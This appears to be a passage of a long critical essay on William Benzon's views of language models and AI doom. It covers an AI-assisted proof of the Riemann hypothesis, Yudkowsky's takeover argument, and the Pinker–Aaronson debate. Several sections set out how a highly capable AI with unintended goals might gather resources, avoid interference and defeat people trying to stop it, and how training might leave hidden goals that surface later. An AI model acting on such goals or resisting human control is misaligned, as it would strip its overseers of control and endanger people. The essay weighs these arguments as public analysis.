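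He relies here on a 1975 paper by Miriam Yevick about identifying objects by sight. She showed that step-by-step symbolic processing is more efficient for geometrically simple objects, and neural networks for complex ones. AI researchers began with symbolic methods in the 1950s and arrived at neural networks in the 2010s, but Benzon says they did not recognize that the method has to fit the world. He says the leading researchers "don't know what they're doing" in that sense, which he admits is a bit peculiar.

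Yevick's result concerned vision, and Benzon stretches it to intelligence in general. His historical account also weakens his case, because if neural networks are the right method for a complex world, AI researchers found that method without the theory. Benzon himself used a language model to state what he says the builders of such models missed. The wording of the first principle came from Claude, and Claude 4.5 generated the article that develops it after several days of dialog with him.

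### Exploring the wilderness

That way of working follows the remedy Benzon proposed in early 2024 in his column *Western Metaphysics is Imploding*. The metaphysics is a set of inherited categories that talking machines do not fit. In a post on Wolfram's account of ChatGPT, Benzon draws the traditional scheme, the Great Chain of Being, as a ladder. A rock has weight, a plant also grows, an animal can also move and see, and only a human can speak. He sketches another ladder for manufactured things, which runs from simple parts through assemblies and engines to computers. ChatGPT belongs on the second ladder because of how it is made, yet it can speak, which the first ladder reserves for humans. Benzon had observed in 2020 that people form strange views about computers because computers are plainly inanimate, yet we communicate with them in language.

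He proposes that people explore the digital wilderness by mapping the concepts inside the models, and that they use the models to integrate knowledge. The mapping would need people who have studied language and culture, the counterparts of the whale experts his captain lacks. Integration is attractive because a single model has trained on more biology, law and poetry than any scholar could read. But, as in the Macksey game, someone who knows the fields still has to judge each connection.

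### Has AI become a monoculture?

Two years later, Benzon summarized his March 2026 column in *The Paradox of Contemporary AI @3QD* (2026). He wrote that LLMs had been a brilliant technical success, but that this success had produced an intellectual monoculture, which left researchers with fewer ideas to draw on and would make further progress much harder.

Benzon puts part of the blame on universities. When he entered Johns Hopkins in 1965, it had just received Ford Foundation money for an interdisciplinary Humanities Center. He believes it has since added two more such centers, yet the traditional disciplines still dominate the university. This is his observation of a single university, and the pattern he describes is much older than ChatGPT. It might explain why so few outsiders have offered AI researchers an alternative, but it isn't evidence that LLMs narrowed anything.

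Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos provide better evidence in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They analyzed the topics of AI preprints and found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving private companies was less diverse than academic work, more influential, and concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. These findings give Benzon's worry some empirical support, but the trend began before ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT made it worse, someone would have to repeat the analysis for the years since 2022.

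The most striking AI results of 2026 also came from a mixture of methods, with an LLM paired with a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that applies explicit logical rules, much like the symbolic AI of Benzon's youth. In 2020 he agreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Gary Marcus that neural networks needed some symbolic computing added to them. The pairing supports that advice and weakens the charge of monoculture, although an LLM still comes up with the proofs.

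### Proofs without explanations

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs the next day and found every step valid. In July AI had settled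 the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) that the proof had already passed a Lean check by the time he woke up.

These proofs leave Benzon's claim about the models largely intact. Mathematics deals in relations among abstract objects, which nobody knows through the senses, so a system that runs on relationality should be at its best there. Lean also makes mathematics a little like chess, since a program can tell for certain whether a proof has succeeded. But nobody can list the possible ideas for a proof the way a program lists chess moves, and Claude has had to supply some of those ideas. When an earlier Claude result advanced the study of how primes are distributed, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

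His doubts about progress have held up less well. In 2020 he wrote that moving beyond GPT-3's level would require understanding what the system was doing. Its successors have gone far beyond that level, though their builders still understand them only in part. Less than eight months after he warned that the monoculture would make progress much harder, an LLM helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Other ideas might have led even further, but nobody can measure what the field would have achieved with them.

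Benzon would likely reply that performance is not explanation, and the Riemann proof supports this. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop." As Romero observes, we now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh had warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts AI's successes but argues that LLMs don't necessarily understand language as humans do just because they appear to. Benzon's reply supports his claim that the builders lack a theory, since a correct proof does not reveal how Claude came up with its part. But it doesn't defend his forecasts,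 which were about performance.

The proof also raises a problem for Benzon's hope of making a model's hidden ontology explicit. Alpöge's 17 million lines include every inference, but people still can't follow the argument. An ontology extracted from an LLM might be just as hard to read.

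## Why does Benzon reject predictions of AI doom, and do his arguments hold?

Benzon sees the obscurity of LLMs as a reason to explore them, while Eliezer Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to stop building them. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known of the Rationalists, a community that grew up around LessWrong and tries to reason by the rules of probability. In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin*, which he called a poorly organized list of rants about why AGI would kill everyone. Benzon cited the list that September in his column *On the Cult of AI Doom*, but he did not go through its arguments because he wanted to explain why people believed its conclusion.

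The argument for doom starts with AI companies trying to build systems that can do anything a human can do, a goal that MIRI's *The Problem* describes as seemingly within reach. Such systems could go on to surpass people. Nobody knows how to set the aims of a system like that, and almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A very capable system with different aims from ours could therefore destroy humanity without hating anyone.

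### Forecasting AGI without a definition

Benzon objected that AGI is not defined well enough to forecast. He quoted predictions from Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts, of 2029 for a weak form of AGI and 2042 for a stronger one.

Metaculus did define both. The weak system had to pass a set of tests that included the math section of the SAT and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger one had to get through two hours of questioning by judges trying to identify it as a machine, and also assemble a model car. People can make sensible forecasts about targets like these, but they can't infer extinction from them, because a machine might pass every test on both lists and still be unable to run a company, let alone overpower a civilization.

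Forecast dates have since moved much closer. By late 2026 some prominent forecasters and AI researchers expected AGI, or something near it, within about three years. Some of them meant AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, and others meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Neither target is quite the one Metaculus used, so Benzon's complaint about definitions still applies, though it matters less than it did. An imprecise term still allows a rough forecast, as parents can be fairly sure of the decade in which a child will become an adult without being able to name the day. And the argument for doom requires only that machines can outdo people at tasks such as planning, persuasion and engineering, whether or not we call them AGI.

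### A badge of membership

Benzon also argued that belief in doom serves believers as a badge of membership. A belief that outsiders find absurd suits this purpose because anyone who says it aloud risks ridicule. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a milder complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He adds that many other people had been analyzing the risks soberly for years.

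Rationalists do argue with Yudkowsky in public. Three months before Benzon's column, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted a long account of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, and for a while it was the most upvoted post on LessWrong. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than their earlier writing. A LessWrong post, *Book Review*, accepts the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies." Members of the community differ so much about AI doom that their shared badge, if they have one, may be taking the question seriously.

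Even a correct account of people's motives would not show that they are wrong. The Guardian's reviewer made this point about Yudkowsky in a passage that Currier (2025) reproduces in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. The reviewer counted it against Yudkowsky that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest, but observed that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

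Critics of doom predictions have motives too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to people who had told them that their company's work would destroy the world. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the doom thesis a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. The bubble may explain some of the attention the thesis gets, but it doesn't make AI any safer.

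### Researchers who did not design the mechanisms

Benzon's explanation of why deep-learning researchers in particular find doom believable is more convincing. People who built symbolic programs designed the mechanisms themselves, even if the programs could surprise them. Deep-learning researchers design a network and a training procedure, and the training produces mechanisms that nobody designed. Benzon thinks this makes the researchers feel that they are not in control.

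They probably do feel that way, and they are right to, because someone who can't inspect how a system works has less control over it. That reduced control is one of the premises of the argument for doom, so Benzon's explanation gives his opponents some support. It also fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he began warning about superintelligence years before deep learning became the dominant approach in the field.

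### The comparison with Japan

Benzon argued that Japanese culture does not share the fear of AI doom, and took this as a sign that the fear comes from culture. If the danger were plain from the technology itself, people in every technologically advanced country would presumably see it.

Two surveys together give him partial support, though neither asked about extinction. In a 2023 Ipsos poll of 31 countries, 23% of respondents in Japan said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share in any country, compared with 69% in Australia, the highest. But Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who surveyed 467 people from seven countries about robots in a 2007 paper, found that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests and that Americans were the most positive.

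Japanese fiction is mixed evidence as well. In Osamu Tezuka's manga *Metropolis*, an artificial being leads robots in a revolt against humans, and *Gojira*, the original Godzilla film, is about a monster awakened by hydrogen bomb tests. Benzon knows both works well, and used them as examples of symmetrical plots in a comment he reposted in *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

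History is better evidence than Japan for the influence of culture and experience. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin saw the first balloons, foresaw war in the air, and hoped the prospect would convince rulers that war was folly. The fear came only with the Second Industrial Revolution, from about the 1860s. Palladium's explanation is that industrial technology had not changed most people's daily lives before then. This suggests that technology doesn't automatically produce dread. But the people of the 1770s were calm at the start of an upheaval that transformed the world, so calm is a poor guide to what is coming.

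### From cult to counterculture

A year after the first column, Benzon had grown dissatisfied with it. In *New account of AI Doom @3QD* (2023), he introduced his column of 11 September 2023, *A New Counter Culture: From the Reification of IQ to the AI Apocalypse*. He still believed doom was a cult phenomenon, but thought that calling it a cult "explains nothing."

His new comparison was with the counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s, which he had known as an "eager observer and fellow traveler." That movement had psychedelic experience at its center and looked forward to an age of peace and love. The Rationalists have Bayesian reasoning at theirs, and fear the end of humanity. Bayesian reasoning is a rule for changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence:

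P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Benzon said he would leave the probabilities to others, which is a serious omission because rationalists state their fear of AI doom as a probability and argue about what should raise or lower it. A critic who leaves the probabilities out can describe the community very well without addressing its main claim.

Benzon was more interested in how people came to think of intelligence as something a machine could have in unlimited amounts. His story starts with Adrian Monk, the television detective who notices what everyone else misses but can barely cope with ordinary life. It then turns to the intelligence tests of the late nineteenth century and to IQ, which turned intelligence into a number. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers set out to build intelligence into machines. People came to treat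 intelligence as a single thing that one number can measure and that can increase without limit, which Benzon calls the reification of intelligence.

### Intelligence and acceleration

Benzon's best argument here is an analogy with cars. Acceleration is real and easy to measure, but no part of a car contains it. It depends on the whole car:

acceleration = (driving force − resistance) / mass

A car's acceleration depends on the engine, the gears and the grip of the tires, so nobody can improve a car by adding acceleration as if it were a part. Benzon argues that intelligence is likewise a property of a whole mind at work, rather than one of its ingredients.

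He applies this to a diagram of Yudkowsky's that places minds along one line, from a mouse up through humans to superintelligence. The diagram suggests that they all have different amounts of the same thing, and that a machine could keep moving along the line. He is equally suspicious of forecasts based on the brain's computing power. A forecaster might multiply 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each and 10^2 signals per second to get 10^16 operations per second, then estimate when computers will reach that speed. But a computer that fast would be no more intelligent than a slow one if it ran the wrong program.

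Benzon's analogy between intelligence and a car's acceleration shows that a measure of performance is not a mechanism, but it doesn't show that AI must stop improving anywhere near the human level. Engineers have made cars accelerate much faster by changing the parts, and a faster car can endanger a pedestrian even though acceleration isn't a substance. AI developers have likewise improved performance across many tasks at once by using more computing power, more data and better training, without a theory of intelligence.

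### Pinker, Aaronson and a faster Einstein

Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated many of these questions in the summer of 2022, before Benzon wrote either column. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker argues that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, not a superpower. He defines it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so he expects better and better gadgets but no all-powerful superintelligence.

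Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. He offered instead the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. In one year it would have the thoughts that Einstein would have had in a thousand. If it were joined by similar simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and they could all copy themselves, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth.

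Pinker replied that speed helps little in searching an exponentially large space, such as the space of possible scientific theories. If a theory takes *n* binary digits to write down, there are 2^*n* candidates. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten digits longer. Aaronson answered that this changed the example, in which the simulation already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space before it is sped up.

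Aaronson was right about that, but Pinker had another point that holds up better. Science depends on experiments, and more thinking would not make a particle accelerator or a clinical trial run faster. A thousand times as much thinking per year would therefore not produce a thousand times as much science. This limit is weakest in fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check the work and where recent AI systems have made some of their most striking advances.

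They returned to IQ in July, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). The writer Sarah Constantin had asked why Pinker, who defends IQ as a measure of people, would not let anyone extrapolate it to machines. IQ tests work because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarize the pattern with a general factor, *g*:

score on one part ≈ weight of that part × *g* + skills specific to that part

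Pinker said that *g* describes differences within the human range and doesn't explain how a mind works. Simple programs of the 1970s could already far outperform people at memorizing digits, and it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

Aaronson set IQ aside and asked what happens when machines can do everything important that people can do, much better. He saw no reason to think the human brain was near the physical limit, because the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs had held back human evolution. This is also the best reply to Benzon, since the argument for doom doesn't depend on IQ, only on what machines can do. Pinker's definition even supports that argument. A system that could attain its goals in a wide enough range of environments, including ones where people were trying to stop it, would be dangerous whatever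 it scored on a test.

Benzon, who shares Pinker's liking for mechanisms, took his side in the discussion. In *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), he emphasized the part of Pinker's definition that treats intelligence as a relation between a device and its environment. That is a good reason to distrust a single scale from mouse to superintelligence, since a mouse is well suited to its own environment. But it gives no reason to think that machines will stay confined to narrow environments, and the same LLM can now write software, argue about law and help with a proof.

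### A closed world and a Schelling point

Benzon also reads belief in doom as a wish for a closed world, one with fixed rules like chess. The actual future is open, since people keep coming up with things nobody had a concept for. Since 2015 he has argued that the real singularity is the emergence of new ways of thinking, on the scale of those that accompanied the Industrial Revolution.

It is hard to see how anyone could test for an unconscious wish, and Yudkowsky has spent two decades trying to prevent the outcome he supposedly wants. Aaronson makes the useful part of the argument without the psychology in *Should GPT exist?*, where he declines to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades, utopian or dystopian, because people can see only a short distance ahead. This is a fair objection to near-certainty about doom, but it also applies to the view that the risk is negligible,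 since that too is a confident claim about the distant future.

In the same post, Aaronson says he might accept up to a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A commenter replied that so much uncertainty made any estimate of the actual chance below 30% unreasonable. Neither number comes from a calculation, but the commenter was right that uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to worry less about it.

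Benzon also interprets doom as a Schelling point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people converge on because it stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in New York but can't communicate might both go to Grand Central Terminal at noon. Extinction stands out among possible disasters in the same way, so it can bring together people with otherwise quite different worries about technology.

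Barnett and colleagues complain that there is no standard argument for doom that they can respond to, and no single text that unites the AI safety community. This fits the idea of doom as a Schelling point, since people could agree on the conclusion for different reasons. But a real danger that could come about in several ways would produce the same pattern. The idea helps explain how the movement stays united, but doesn't show whether its predictions are right.

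### What Benzon concedes

Benzon accepts one of Yudkowsky's most important premises, that "we do not know how to get goals into a system." This is because developers never write a goal into an LLM. They only adjust its weights until its behavior looks right. More than one internal goal could produce the same good behavior during training, and those goals might lead to different behavior only later, in a situation the training did not cover.

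It helps to see where this leaves the disagreement. The chance of doom is roughly a product of three others:

P(doom) = P(capable) × P(bad goals | capable) × P(nobody stops it | capable, bad goals)

Giving all three steps even odds puts the probability of doom at 12.5%. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) also breaks the question into parts to produce rough estimates. Benzon's argument about reification addresses the first step, and his concession about goals makes it harder to keep the probability of the second low. He says little about the third. His case therefore depends heavily on AI not becoming capable enough, which is the point that events since 2022 have weakened most.

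He also concedes that the Rationalists have earned a place in the debate. Aaronson goes further and gives them "eternal credit" for making people take the scenario seriously. By 2025 he had moved closer to their view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he admits that he failed to see as far ahead as they did and says that the least he can do is update his views.

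### Scientists outside the community

Benzon's account of a counterculture is less good at explaining why people who never belonged to it also fear AI doom. Miron, who is skeptical of doom, lists several such people in *Will AI Destroy the World?* Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, warns of catastrophic outcomes, and Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's most widely used textbook, compares the AI race to Russian roulette. Company heads are worried as well. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really really badly," which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

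Benzon might answer that these people know computing but not the mind, as he says of AI experts generally. That doesn't fit Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, and it fits Douglas Hofstadter even less, since he has spent his career studying analogy and the mind. In 2022 Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but according to Aaronson, he was also terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

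Miron himself replies that experts have been wrong before. In 1946 Einstein's committee of atomic scientists warned that nuclear weapons would surely destroy civilization, and they haven't. But eighty years of survival don't show that the danger was imaginary, and fear of it led governments to sign treaties and set up safeguards. The better lesson is to distrust predictions made with certainty. Hinton's estimate leaves a good chance that he is worrying about nothing, but it is still far too high to ignore.

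### A different worry in 2026

Talk of extinction had faded by the spring of 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). People had started using AI for work, school and birthday parties, though Soares was still making his case. Meanwhile, the models had become much more capable. Public alarm evidently changes independently of the models' capabilities, as Benzon's cultural account would predict, so neither the alarm nor its fading is much of a guide to the risk.

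Benzon's attention had also moved, and his column that March was about monoculture and failing institutions. In *The Paradox of Contemporary AI @3QD*, he wrote that AI experts don't realize how shallow their knowledge is, "and neither does anyone else." He also wondered whether AI might force institutions to change. In May he said he shared the anxiety about AI that Americans of both parties were reporting in polls.

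Benzon now thinks that institutions such as universities, companies and governments are failing, and they would have to notice and stop a dangerous system if one ever appeared. His view therefore bears on the third term of the product, which his earlier columns mostly did not address. He did not present this as a change of mind about doom.
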